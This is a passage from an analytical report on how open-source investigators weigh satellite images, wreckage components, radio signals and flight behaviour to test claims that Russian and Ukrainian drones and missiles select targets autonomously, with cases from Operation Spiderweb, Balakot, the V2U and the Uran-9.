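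A long series of images can settle questions that a single pair leaves open. Trench Art's *Ukraine's Smuggled Drone Raid May Have Knocked Out an 8th Tu-95 Bomber* follows one aircraft at Olenya with a dark smudge beneath it after the raid. An analyst known as The Military Watch at first left it off the list of losses, because fuel from a burning neighbour or soot from the fire hoses could have made the mark. On 8 July the bomber was still in the same spot, although Russia was moving most of the others to its Far East. By 11 July crews had towed it aside, exposing a large scorched area. When it had still not left the base two weeks later, the analyst listed it as damaged.

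Whether the aircraft could fly before the raid is a separate question. Drone video shows an attack on two A-50 radar planes at the Ivanovo base, but at least one lacked some of its engines, and TWZ considered it very possible that neither was in service. Russia also called them non-operational, but Ukrainska Pravda's *A dying breed* (2025) reports that CyberBoroshno has disproved this. In July 2026, satellite images confirmed President Zelenskyy's announcement that Ukraine had destroyed a Tu-95 at the Engels-2 base, TechRadar reported. But The Insider's *Less than half of Russia’s prewar fleet of Tu-95MS strategic bombers remains* (2026) reports that the two Tu-95s Ukraine destroyed there that summer had no propellers.

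The images also contradict Russia's account of Spiderweb. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that the drones had damaged the aircraft without destroying them and that Russia would restore them, but pictures of Belaya and Olenya show burnt-out wrecks. AviVector, a Ukrainian project that analysed images of the whole Tu-95 fleet from 19 October 2026, still counted seven as destroyed in the raid and judged only 24 of Russia's 55 pre-war Tu-95s to be operational.

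### Operation Spiderweb: did AI guide the drones?

None of these images helps verify the SBU's other claim, about what controlled the drones in the last minutes of their flight. The pictures that analysts used date from a day or more later, and a burnt Tu-95 looks the same from orbit whether a pilot in Ukraine or software steered the drone into its fuel tank. There was also no control station near the airfields to photograph. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, the pilots flew the drones from outside Russia, using Russian mobile phone networks.

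The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) claimed less than many retellings suggest. It wrote that some drones "switched to a pre-planned route using AI after losing signal" and that the warhead went off automatically on contact with a specific target. An ordinary autopilot can follow a planned route without a signal. The drones ran ArduPilot, free software that hobbyists use, and Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) credits it with keeping them on course when pilots temporarily lost the signal. The SBU did not say that software had chosen any bomber as a target, and neither a pre-programmed position nor lock-on guidance would require software to make that choice.

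There is fairly good evidence that humans chose the targets and did much of the flying. Vasyl Malyuk, then head of the SBU, told journalists that each operator had been assigned a specific plane, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025). An SBU source told Kyiv Post that the drones could be "remotely operated in real time" from thousands of kilometres away. Both accounts come from the agency that made the AI claim, and neither rules out that some drones finished the attack without a pilot.

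CSIS thinks that image-recognition software probably helped the pilots aim. It argues that the SBU had studied the weak points of bombers preserved in Ukrainian museums, and that the drones then hit those points. But a good pilot could have learned from the same museum pieces, so accurate hits are weak evidence that software helped. CSIS acknowledges that there is "no public confirmation" of autonomous strikes using AI, and CEPA found "no direct evidence" that machine vision guided the drones at the end of their flight.

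Some publications verified the number of aircraft hit but repeated the AI claim without checking it. OSW, a Polish research institute, used footage and satellite images to confirm that 12 bombers were lost or damaged. It also stated as fact that the drones had AI-based guidance, and called the raid the first mass use of such weapons. Euromaidan Press described all 117 drones as "AI-powered", although the SBU had said only that some had switched to AI. The day after the raid, the Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a survey of Russian and Ukrainian drone programmes, which judged that neither country had yet used AI drones at scale.

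### Balakot

India's claim about an airstrike in February 2019 was easier to test with satellite images because it concerned a few fixed buildings. India said that its warplanes had hit a training camp of the Islamist group Jaish-e-Mohammad near Balakot, Pakistan, on 26 February and killed a large number of militants. DFRLab's *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* (2019) compared Planet images from 25 and 27 February and found signs of impact only in woodland.

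A sharper Planet image followed, showing details as small as 72 centimetres. Howell, Doyle and Scarr (2019) reported for Reuters, in *Satellite images show buildings still standing at Indian bombing site*, that at least six buildings of the group's religious school were standing on 4 March. The image differed little from one taken in April 2018, according to Military Periscope's *Imagery Shows Site Of Indian Strike Largely Intact* (2019).

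Defenders of the Indian account had two replies. The Quint's *Satellite Images vs Bunker Buster Ammo* cites Indian media reports that the bombs had penetrating warheads and had damaged the buildings internally. An Indian analyst thought that the site had probably been hit and then repaired. Both are possible, since a hole narrower than 72 centimetres could escape notice and six days is long enough to patch a roof. Pakistan is much less likely to have rebuilt a destroyed camp in that time, especially as the image from 27 February shows no damaged buildings. The pictures are strong evidence against the claim that India destroyed the camp, but they do not rule out a bomb passing through a roof, and they cannot show how many people were inside.

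### Looking for autonomy from orbit

Satellite images could provide some circumstantial evidence about autonomous weapons. Kristensen and colleagues use commercial images to follow Russian missile silos, submarine bases and warhead stores, which are large and stay in one place. Drone programmes are harder to follow, and a remotely piloted fleet may look exactly like one that selects its own targets.

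Satellite images of a test range might show old tanks and trucks laid out among craters, perhaps with dummy vehicles mixed in. That layout would work equally well for testing whether software can distinguish real targets from dummies and for training human pilots. Even an image of a wrecked tank beside an untouched dummy would not show whether a person or software had told them apart.

Analysts can count bombers in satellite images because bombers usually stand in the open, but drones can be hidden. The SBU hid 117 drones on lorries, and Trench Art's *91% of Russia's Bear Bombers Are Parked Wing-to-Wing at 1 Base* quotes a group that found at least 12 concrete shelters at Saky, in Crimea, with jets and larger drones inside. An army with far more drones than pilots isn't necessarily planning for autonomy, because one pilot can fly many expendable drones in succession, and other drones can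 follow programmed routes to fixed coordinates.

Large drones often need ground control stations, and satellites may be able to photograph the stations' antennas. A station shows that people can communicate with the drones, but it doesn't rule out autonomy, because a human supervising an autonomous weapon also needs a communication link. The absence of a station is weak evidence of autonomy, since the pilots in Operation Spiderweb controlled their drones from another country over a public phone network.

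Satellite images can show activity at weapons factories. AviVector's images show that two Tu-160M bombers moved into a new workshop in Kazan on 18 March 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Only One-Third of Russia’s Tu-160M Fleet Used in Strikes Against Ukraine*. Similar images of new halls and lorry traffic at a drone plant could support a rough estimate of output. They would not show which processors went into the drones, and a later software update could let those drones select their own targets without any visible change to the plant.

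Nuclear analysts have a similar difficulty with weapons that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Nearly all of Russia's launchers for shorter-range nuclear weapons are of this kind, and Kristensen and colleagues warn that assigning a nuclear warhead to each would probably inflate the total. They estimate that Russia has about 1,794 warheads for these shorter-range weapons, but they don't have high confidence in that figure. For long-range weapons, they could start from the totals Russia declared under the New START treaty and use satellite images to help work out the breakdown. Russia has supplied no such data since September 2022, and they expect confidence in the estimates to fall. Analysts of autonomous weapons have never had declared totals to work from.

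## Wreckage and electronic components

When a drone crashes without exploding, investigators can open it and inspect the parts inside, which they cannot do from video or satellite images. They can read the labels on its circuit boards, ask manufacturers who bought the parts, and check whether it carries a radio, a camera or a computer fast enough to recognise a truck. Most attacks leave much less than a whole drone, so investigators usually start with pieces of bent metal.

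### Identifying a weapon from fragments

The curve of a piece of casing gives a rough diameter for the whole weapon. If a fragment of a shell's wall measures $c$ from edge to edge and bulges outwards by $s$ in the middle, the shell's radius is

$$r = \frac{c^2}{8s} + \frac{s}{2}$$

A fragment 100 mm wide with a bulge of 18.3 mm comes from a shell 155 mm across, the usual calibre of Western heavy artillery. If the bulge is 18.8 mm, the shell was 152 mm across, the Soviet standard. An explosion can easily bend steel by more than this half-millimetre difference. Curvature may therefore show that the fragment came from a heavy artillery shell, but not whether the shell was of Western or Soviet design.

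Investigators look for markings or for a part with a distinctive shape, such as a fuze or a tail fin. A data plate or a painted code can give the model, the factory and the year. Some specialists can work from very small details. Nic Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services (ARES), recalls an expert on 1970s East German ammunition packaging who studied its typefaces and letter spacing.

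Few journalists know such people. Joe Dyke of the monitoring group Airwars used to send photographs from every investigation to the same five or six experts, who sometimes replied that the pictures showed only "some metal". Dyke and Jenzen-Jones therefore set up the Open Source Munitions Portal, a free online collection of reference photographs. Bellingcat's *Using the Open Source Munitions Portal* (2025), which they wrote with a colleague, explains the collection. Older reference pictures mostly showed intact weapons, while the portal shows what investigators find. By March 2025 it held about 860 images covering some 200 types of munition.

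At least two ARES specialists check each image and, where they can, offer a tentative identification. They distinguish classifying an object (as an air-dropped guided bomb, for example) from identifying its make and model, because an image may support only the classification. In one photograph from Gaza they noticed two nose cones from the GBU-39, a small American guided bomb, so at least two bombs had left debris there. ARES works mostly from photographs, and its founders warn about false matches. Even a correct match doesn't show whether someone moved the fragment before photographing it, so investigators still have to establish the place and date.

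### Tracing parts to a supplier

Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, sends field teams to photograph captured weapons and the parts inside them. It then gives the manufacturer a part's serial number and asks who bought it, asks that buyer the same question, and continues until someone cannot or will not answer. It also compares parts from different wars, and one such comparison produced evidence against a government's denial.

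Iran has repeatedly denied arming the Houthi movement, which controls much of northern Yemen. In February 2020 Conflict Armament Research reported that the Houthis' drones contained a type of gyroscope, an instrument that senses how far an aircraft is tilting, which the organisation had found only in Iranian-made drones. The gyroscope matched those in Iranian drones that had come down in Afghanistan and Iraq. UN experts separately reported a similar gyroscope in a cruise missile fired at Saudi Arabia.

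Matching parts in several weapons make it very unlikely that the Houthis developed them without Iranian help, although a smuggler could in theory have supplied the gyroscopes without Tehran's approval. Iran did not change its position. The gyroscopes are good evidence about who supplied the drones but not about who chose their targets, since every drone has to stay level however its targets are chosen.

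### The V2U

Most published evidence about AI hardware in Russian weapons comes from Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the DIU. It runs a public database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, which listed 6,377 components from 214 weapons on 13 November 2026. The DIU built the database to help stop the trade in parts, so it covers foreign components and is not a full inventory of any weapon.

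The DIU published its findings on the V2U on 9 June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who works closely with the military, also inspected recovered V2Us. The drone's computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin module on a board from the Chinese company Leetop. It also has a good camera, a downward-facing laser rangefinder, a 128-gigabyte drive and a single satellite-navigation module.

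The DIU inferred from these parts that the V2U navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, describes this as an assumption. But the agency stated as fact that the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The published parts support that claim less well than the assumption about navigation. Terrain matching also requires a fast computer, so the Jetson would be useful even if a human chose every target.

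Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes more limited software, which recognises objects and can guide the drone to the target automatically. That would be consistent with lock-on guidance. The V2U also carries a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, so a pilot can fly it over the mobile network using its camera. The hardware therefore does not rule out remote piloting, lock-on guidance or autonomous target selection.

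Sources disagree about which board the V2U uses. The DIU named it as a Leetop A203, Long War Journal calls it an A603, and TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) refers to a Jetson developer kit, a version sold for experimenting. Russia has changed the V2U's design over time, so the descriptions may come from different drones, or someone may have made a mistake. An investigator asking Leetop for its sales records would need to know which explanation is correct.

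Photographs of the wreckage also show wings painted in different colours. Beskrestnov thinks the drones use the colours to recognise one another in a formation. This is an inference, and ground crews also have reasons to colour-code aircraft.

### The Shahed MS001

The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that normally flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch. In June 2025 the DIU gave UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian news site, an analysis of an unusual Geran-2. "MS001" is the number on that drone, though many articles use it as the name of a new model.

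Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* lists the drone's 97 foreign components by country, 65 of them from American companies. The components include a Jetson computer, a jam-resistant antenna array and an encoder that converts analogue camera footage into high-definition digital video. Despite the drone's Russian markings, the DIU thought that its components were probably of Iranian origin and that Russia had only done the final assembly.

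Litnarovych writes that the computer "is believed to enable" target recognition and guidance at the end of the flight, but that the use of AI to change route or avoid air defences is unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the encoder prepared video for a distant operator or only converted the picture into a form that the Jetson could read.

Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes a LinkedIn post in which Ukrainian major general Vladyslav Klochkov described a drone that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". Klochkov supported this with a list of parts, including a radio modem for telemetry and communication between drones. Such a modem may also be able to receive commands. Klochkov may have had other evidence, but nothing on the list shows that the drone decided anything.

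### The S-71M missile

The S-71M Monochrome is a new Russian air-launched cruise missile. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (12 August 2026) reports that a Jetson Orin module was found in one and concludes only that this "may indicate" the use of AI. The agency did not say publicly what the module was connected to.

The module's manufacture date is more informative. Dovhaniuk reports in *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* that the DIU database gives it as March 2025. Russia cannot have taken the module from stocks bought before the 2022 invasion, so it was installed in the missile between March 2025 and August 2026.

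An investigator who relied on either of two later articles would think the physical evidence stronger than it is. The DIU's announcement also covered a radar seeker from the Geran-2, a camera from another drone and parts of the Kinzhal missile, but Dovhaniuk lists all of these as components of the S-71M. By November, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) described the weapons with Jetson modules as equipped with machine vision and AI, omitting the "may" used in August.

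The Jetson could serve several functions in a cruise missile. 凤凰网's *俄巡航导弹惊现AI芯片！英伟达回应* (2026), a Chinese account of the discovery, suggests that it recognises images and helps to guide the missile at the end of its flight. In such a design, the module can work only as a sensor and pass its results to a separate computer that steers the missile. An engineer would have to trace the wiring and read the software on both computers to find out whether the module can choose a target.

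### What a missing part can prove

Zachary Kallenborn and Marcel Plichta have tried to use lists of a drone's components as evidence of how it was controlled. Their article *Sherlock Drone*, in the journal of the British defence institute RUSI, discusses drone forensics in general. In an essay based on it, Kallenborn puts most weight on missing parts. He treats the absence of an AI chip as evidence against autonomy and the absence of a command receiver as evidence for it.

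The reason a missing chip could matter more than a present one is easiest to see with odds. Evidence changes the odds that a drone can choose its own targets as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if it can})}{P(\text{evidence if it cannot})}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 percent of drones able to choose targets from video carry a dedicated AI computer, and that 60 percent of other camera drones carry one too, for navigation or lock-on guidance. An investigator who initially sees a 20 percent chance that a camera drone can choose targets from video should raise that estimate only to about 28 percent after finding the computer, but lower it to about 3 percent after establishing that there is none.

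Finding a chip in a drone does little to prove that the drone attacks autonomously. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, found nine Nvidia entries in the DIU database. Some come from Zala reconnaissance drones and others from the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition. According to Ukraine's anti-corruption agency (NACP, 2024), the Lancet can track a target and then attack it after an operator gives the command, so at least one attack drone with Nvidia parts can operate with a human in the loop.

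The argument from absence is weaker than it looks because it depends on the figure of 95 percent. Small image-recognition models can run on ordinary processors, though more slowly, and many cheap chips for phones and cameras include circuits for running them. Kallenborn himself points out that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. If only 70 percent of drones able to choose targets carry a dedicated AI computer, failing to find one lowers the estimate only from 20 percent to about 16. Programmable chips also make the search harder, because their function depends on how an engineer has configured them. The MS001 contained one from the American company Xilinx that can either process radio signals or run a recognition model.

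The Harpy needs no image recognition, and the radar seeker in the DIU's August announcement would let a Geran-2 search for targets in a similar way. The agency says Russia has begun fitting these seekers so that the drones can detect and attack air-defence systems and radar stations. Neither searching for any active radar nor hitting a particular one requires a Jetson, and the seeker looks the same whichever task the crew has given the drone.

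A drone that cannot receive commands offers better evidence, if the investigator has looked for more than an antenna. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that pilots fully control through kilometres of thin optical fibre. These drones need no radio, so an examiner who finds no receiver could mistake one for an autonomous drone. The fibre spool and the small device that turns light into electrical signals would reveal the connection, if they survived. Even if an examiner rules out both radio and cable, the drone may have been heading for coordinates or a stored picture that a person had chosen.

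Investigators can conclude that a drone lacked a component only if they have nearly the whole drone, and they seldom do. An exploding warhead destroys much of the electronics, and fire destroys more. Soldiers who reach the wreck first may keep a useful computer. Kallenborn adds that advanced military drones may self-destruct to stop an enemy from studying them, and may encrypt their data. Most drones that reach a laboratory intact crashed, failed to explode or were brought down by air defences, so they may not be typical of the ones that hit their targets.

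If a part is not listed in the DIU database, that does not show that the weapon lacked that part. The database covers foreign components, so it would not include a Russian-made processor.

### A computer for students and missiles

The Jetson Orin is a small general-purpose computer for machines that interpret camera images without sending them to a data centre. TechSpot lists a basic version at $249. The more powerful Orin NX, which the module in the S-71M resembles, costs €685 with tax at one German shop, according to 凤凰网. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that many companies use Jetsons in defence products, including the American drone maker Skydio and the German company Helsing.

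A Jetson module can run recognition software, but the buyer has to supply that software. The same module can stabilize video, match terrain, follow a truck that a pilot has marked, or look for trucks by itself. An engineer can switch it between these tasks by copying files, without changing the hardware. Investigators therefore need the files to know which task a module was set up to do. They recovered some in the case of the Molniya drones linked to the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026.

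The Jetson is also hard to trace because it has ordinary uses. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells the modules to students, developers and start-ups, that they are not available in Russia, and that it will cut off any distributor that breaks American export rules. But the company acknowledged in OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* that many resellers also sell second-hand modules. It told reporters that it cannot track products after selling them. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, contrasts such hardware with the powerful chips used in data centres, whose export the United States controls much more tightly. A buyer in most countries can get a Jetson without attracting attention and post it onwards.

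The Finnish broadcaster Yle examined customs records of shipments since February 2022 and found at least $108 million worth of Nvidia products going to Russia, most of them already under American or European sanctions. According to TechSpot's summary, there were more than 300 sellers, in countries including China, Thailand, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. Most sellers appear in the records only once, so by the time an investigator identifies one, the next shipment will probably come from another.

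RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* reports that a company registered in Vantaa, Finland, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions, and that prosecutors have charged the Finnish company's chief executive with sanctions violations. But the report does not connect the chips to any particular weapon. To do that, investigators would need to match a serial number from a wreck with one in a seller's records, and a shop that sells single modules over the counter may not have recorded the number.

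## Radio signals and flight behaviour: remote pilot or computer

Investigators can rarely tell from a wreck whether anyone was steering the drone when it hit. Recordings of its radio signals and movements in flight are better evidence, where they exist, but they can make a remotely piloted drone look autonomous, or the reverse.

A remotely operated machine can look autonomous. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and first-person-view drones and no infantry. Russian soldiers would have seen only machines. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the attack as the first fully unmanned operation, but notes that people operated the robots manually from a distance. CSIS also found that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any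 uncrewed machine.

An autonomous drone can also be mistaken for a piloted one. Suppose software picks out a truck and starts the dive while a supervisor watches the video and can call off the attack. This is an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop, but a nearby radio receiver would pick up a video feed and a command link, just as it would if a pilot were flying the drone by hand.

### What a receiver can pick up

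A remotely piloted drone normally uses two radio links, one carrying commands up from the controller and the other carrying video and telemetry (readings such as battery level and position) down. Of the three drones in *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022), one sent simple telemetry, another sent a live video stream, and the third sent both video and detailed information about its position and status.

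The same paper describes earlier work in which an array of antennas found the direction of a drone's controller to within a few degrees. If the error is 3 degrees and the controller is 5 kilometres away, the pilot should be no further from the measured line than

$$5000 \times \tan 3^\circ \approx 260 \text{ metres}$$

A second receiver in another place supplies a second line, and the pilot is near the point where they cross.

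The command link is better evidence of a pilot than the video link, but it is harder to record. The drone sends video from the air, where little blocks its signal, while the pilot may be in a cellar with an antenna pointed away from the receiver. Even a good recording may not show whether a pilot was steering, because many controllers transmit even when the pilot isn't touching the sticks.

The commands themselves would be more informative. *PiNcH* (2019), a paper on detecting drones from their network traffic, describes an experiment in which researchers captured the signal from a typical transmitter and used machine learning to identify which pilot was flying. Their accuracy depended on the drone's flight path. If each pilot leaves a recognisable pattern, an analyst might also be able to tell whether a pilot is using the link at all. Military links are harder to study this way because they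 are often encrypted and may change frequency many times a second.

Few people outside the armed forces can record a drone's radio signals at the right moment. The receiver has to be within range and already recording when the drone passes, because the signals leave no trace for an investigator to examine later. Hobbyists can buy a suitable receiver cheaply, and companies sell drone detectors to airports and power stations. But many countries restrict the interception of private communications, so even a useful civilian recording may fall outside the rules of open-source investigation.

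Armies record far more radio signals than outside researchers do. Kallenborn points out that governments may also intercept orders or discussions about using autonomous weapons. Governments usually keep this material secret, and when they publish an extract, outsiders can rarely check where the recording came from or what the editor removed.

### Drones that transmit nothing

A drone that emits no radio signal may still have a human pilot, connected by optical fibre. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both Russia and Ukraine struggled to develop drones with target-recognition software in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to producing more fibre-optic drones instead. Radio silence near the front may therefore mean that a human was controlling the drone through an unusually reliable connection.

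The fibre stays on the ground after the attack. A strand leading to the point of impact is good evidence of a pilot, although strands from many attacks may cross the same field. The cable's length limits the drone's range, so control by fibre is less likely for a strike far behind the front.

A drone may also keep radio silence because it is following a preset route and does not need to transmit. This explanation works well for a strike on a building but poorly for a strike on a truck that has moved since launch.

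Some drones might receive commands without transmitting anything. An operator could watch the target through a second drone and send the first only a few short instructions, which an observer would miss unless their receiver was tuned to the right frequency at that moment. For a silent group of drones, like the one over Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, investigators therefore have to rule out cables, preset routes and receive-only links before they infer autonomy. They also need to show that their receiver covered the relevant frequencies and could have detected a signal at that distance.

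### Mobile networks and satellites

A drone with a SIM card transmits on the same frequencies as nearby phones and receives its pilot's commands from a nearby phone mast. Direction-finding may lead to the drone or the mast, but not to the pilot, who can be in another country, as in Operation Spiderweb.

*SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, suggests a way to detect a drone that carries equipment for hijacking phones. An analyst would scan the mobile bands, locate the source of a transmission and check whether a known drone is at that position. The same check might reveal a drone that a pilot controls over the mobile network. The survey leaves open how to locate the operator of a malicious drone.

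The phone company's records could help more, since they may show how much data a SIM card sent and received during the flight. A steady upload would suggest that the drone was sending video to someone. But companies rarely give such records to journalists, and heavy traffic would not show whether that person was flying the drone or only supervising it.

A satellite link is even harder to detect from the ground. The drone's antenna concentrates its signal towards the sky, so a receiver below may pick up very little, and the pilot can be on another continent. An investigator who scans only the usual drone frequencies could easily mistake such a drone for one that transmits nothing.

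### Flying on through jamming

Jamming should stop a pilot from steering a drone by radio. If a jammed drone still hits a moving truck, software probably guided it at the end, unless the jamming failed or the pilot was steering through a cable. The software may only have been following a truck that the pilot had already marked.

CSIS reports that Ukrainian lock-on guidance systems could lock onto targets about 1 kilometre away on average in combat, and up to 2 kilometres away in good conditions. At 200 km/h a drone covers those distances in 18 and 36 seconds, so half a minute of flight without a working link is weak evidence of autonomous target selection. But the Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that the cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The two accounts may concern different drones. Both date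 from 2025, and current systems may do better.

A longer flight under jamming would be more informative. If a drone lost every link ten minutes before it struck and then hit a truck that had only just arrived, neither lock-on guidance nor preset coordinates would explain the hit well. An investigator making that argument needs to know that the jamming covered the whole route. Jammers often cover only a limited area or some frequencies, so a drone that loses contact with its pilot over the front line may regain it further on.

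Errors can also suggest that software was steering. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War cites this as one of several reported faults in the drone's lock-on mode. A pilot would have little reason to make that turn, so faulty tracking is a good explanation. But a human could still have chosen the armoured vehicle as the original target.

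### How fast is too fast for a human?

Kallenborn proposes response speed as a sign of autonomy. If a weapon responds much faster than a person can, suitable sensors might record the difference. Video could provide a rough version of this test.

Suppose a drone is diving at a truck at 200 km/h, or about 56 metres a second, when the truck swerves. Assume that a remote pilot needs half a second to correct the drone's course, including the delay on the link, and that an onboard computer needs a tenth of a second. Before the correction, the drone travels

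$$55.6 \times 0.5 \approx 28 \text{ metres} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 55.6 \times 0.1 \approx 5.6 \text{ metres}$$

In video shot at 30 frames a second, the pilot's delay lasts 15 frames and the computer's lasts three. If the video is sharp and uncut, an analyst could tell them apart by counting the frames between the truck's swerve and the drone's turn.

Real footage is less conclusive because both turns begin gradually. The analyst may be able to date each only to within three frames, so the measured delay could be wrong by six. The computer's delay could then appear to last up to nine frames and the pilot's from nine to 21, so the ranges just meet. If a skilled pilot with a fast link needs only 0.3 seconds, the true delay is nine frames and the ranges overlap heavily. Measured delays will also be halved if an editor has doubled the clip's speed.

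A pilot can also anticipate a bend in the road and start turning before the truck does, with no delay. Software can be slow, too, if it runs a demanding recognition model on a cheap processor.

Rapid small corrections are even less useful, because every modern drone has a flight controller that keeps it level, even when a human is flying. *Race Against the Machine* (2023) describes recorded high-speed flights in which a computer sent the drone 160 to 275 commands a second, or about five to nine per frame of ordinary video. The human-piloted flights varied more than the autonomous ones, which suggests that an unusually regular path could be a clue that a computer is flying. But the computer was flying a few laps of a set course, and a drone chasing a truck would not be repeating a course.

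Even a perfect measurement of the correction would show only that software was tracking the truck. The drone was already diving at it when the truck swerved, so a person or a computer had chosen the target earlier.

To test whether software selected the target, the analyst would need to see the moment when the target first became visible. If a truck drives out from behind a barn and the drone turns towards it a tenth of a second later, a human had no time to see the truck and approve the attack. That would be strong evidence that software selected the target, unless the operator had marked the same truck before it went behind the barn. A slow response would be ambiguous, since the software might have been waiting for a human's approval or for a clearer view.

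### Many drones and sudden turns

Kallenborn's other main indicator is scale. He argues that when hundreds of drones fly together, each drone is unlikely to have its own operator, and that people probably cannot coordinate so many at once. He acknowledges that preset routes could produce a similar effect.

An army can also use many pilots, as Ukraine apparently did in Operation Spiderweb. Software can reduce the number of people needed without choosing the targets. *HADRON* (2024), a paper on controlling military drones, notes that one expert can already control several. Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, describes Unikum, a Russian system that can direct ten robots at once. It assigns their roles, sends them to good positions and searches for targets, while an operator is responsible for the attack. From a distance, ten robots under Unikum might look like an autonomous group.

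The published numbers for Russia's most advanced drones in 2025 are too small to support the argument that there were too many for human pilots to fly. The Institute for the Study of War relayed reports of 30 to 50 launches a day of a drone that matches the V2U, in groups of two to six. If each flight lasted an hour, seven pilots could fly all 50 by hand in shifts of just over seven hours. The size of the groups therefore does little to support the claim that the drone selects its own targets.

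Kallenborn therefore adds that investigators should look for changes in behaviour after unexpected events. If air defences shoot down one drone and another immediately takes over its target, the drones may be dividing up the work themselves. But the planners could have given both drones the same coordinates in case the first failed. A sudden turn can also have a simple explanation. *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (2021), a paper on drone forensics, describes flight controllers that use sensors to avoid nearby objects without human help. Other controllers can fly a drone home automatically or complete a planned mission. A person may have set the rules for these functions in advance, and none of these functions involves choosing something to attack.

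Several signs together would be harder to explain without autonomy. Preset routes could explain how hundreds of drones flew under heavy jamming, but not how those drones found trucks that had moved since launch. Investigators would need footage of many separate attacks to see that pattern, and they would still have to rule out a second aircraft sending the drones new instructions.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

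The Uran-9, a Russian armed ground vehicle, is a well-documented example of advertised autonomy that depended on remote control in practice. It weighs about 10 tonnes and carries a 30-millimetre cannon and anti-tank missiles. Army Technology's *Uran-9 unmanned ground combat vehicle* describes an "autonomous mode" in which the vehicle automatically detects, identifies and tracks targets along a path the operator has programmed. In manual mode, an operator controls it from up to 3 kilometres away.

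Russia tested the vehicle in Syria, and Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at a defence ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) reports that operators could control the vehicle from only 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* adds that the cannon had six delays and one complete failure. The vehicle could fire only while stationary.

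Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military robots at the American research organisation CNA, concluded that the losses of control made the Uran-9 practically useless on the battlefield. A vehicle that could find and fight targets alone should have coped much better without its operator. The crew may have had an automatic mode and chosen not to use it, but Anisimov also listed low autonomy among the general problems of such vehicles. The manufacturer's next steps also suggest that the vehicle depended on its operator. Task & Purpose cites a September 2018 report that Kalashnikov was working on the vehicle's "range, response time, and data bandwidth", all of which matter to a remote operator.

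Anisimov's account deserves extra weight because a defence ministry researcher had little to gain from criticising a Russian weapon in public. But the ministry has not released the test data, and Bendett himself added "if true".

Later publications support the account, but two of them rely on the same analyst, Bendett. In Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia's Robot Army* (2021), he said that people routinely described the Uran-9 as able to drive to a human-chosen target and destroy it by itself. But the public test data still showed an operator directing the vehicle. Bendett's chapter in Chatham House's *Advanced military technology in Russia* (2021) found that humans remotely controlled practically all the Russian systems that the military called robotic or autonomous. Thomas provides a separate check from Russian military journals, where two Russian specialists wrote in 2019 that only a human,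 using remote control, could decide to open fire.

Russian officials nevertheless made bolder claims. Asked in March 2018 about fighting with remote-controlled equipment, Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, replied, "This is already a reality," according to Interfax's *Shoigu announces plans to begin serial production of combat robots in 2018* (2018). In April 2021 the defence ministry announced its first unit of strike robots, with five Uran-9 systems comprising 20 combat vehicles, according to the state news agency TASS. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, noted that each set of four robots would come with a lorry-mounted control point. In May, Yeni Safak's *Russia launches mass production of combat robots* (2021) quoted Shoigu as saying that Russia had robots "able to fight autonomously", but did not specify which ones.

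The failures in Syria also gave Russia a practical reason to develop real autonomy. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (2021), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, points out that robots with more autonomy would depend less on secure communications with a command post. The Uran-9's record up to 2021 is therefore strong evidence against the early claims about it, but weak evidence about the robots Russia has built since.

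## Recovered software: the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

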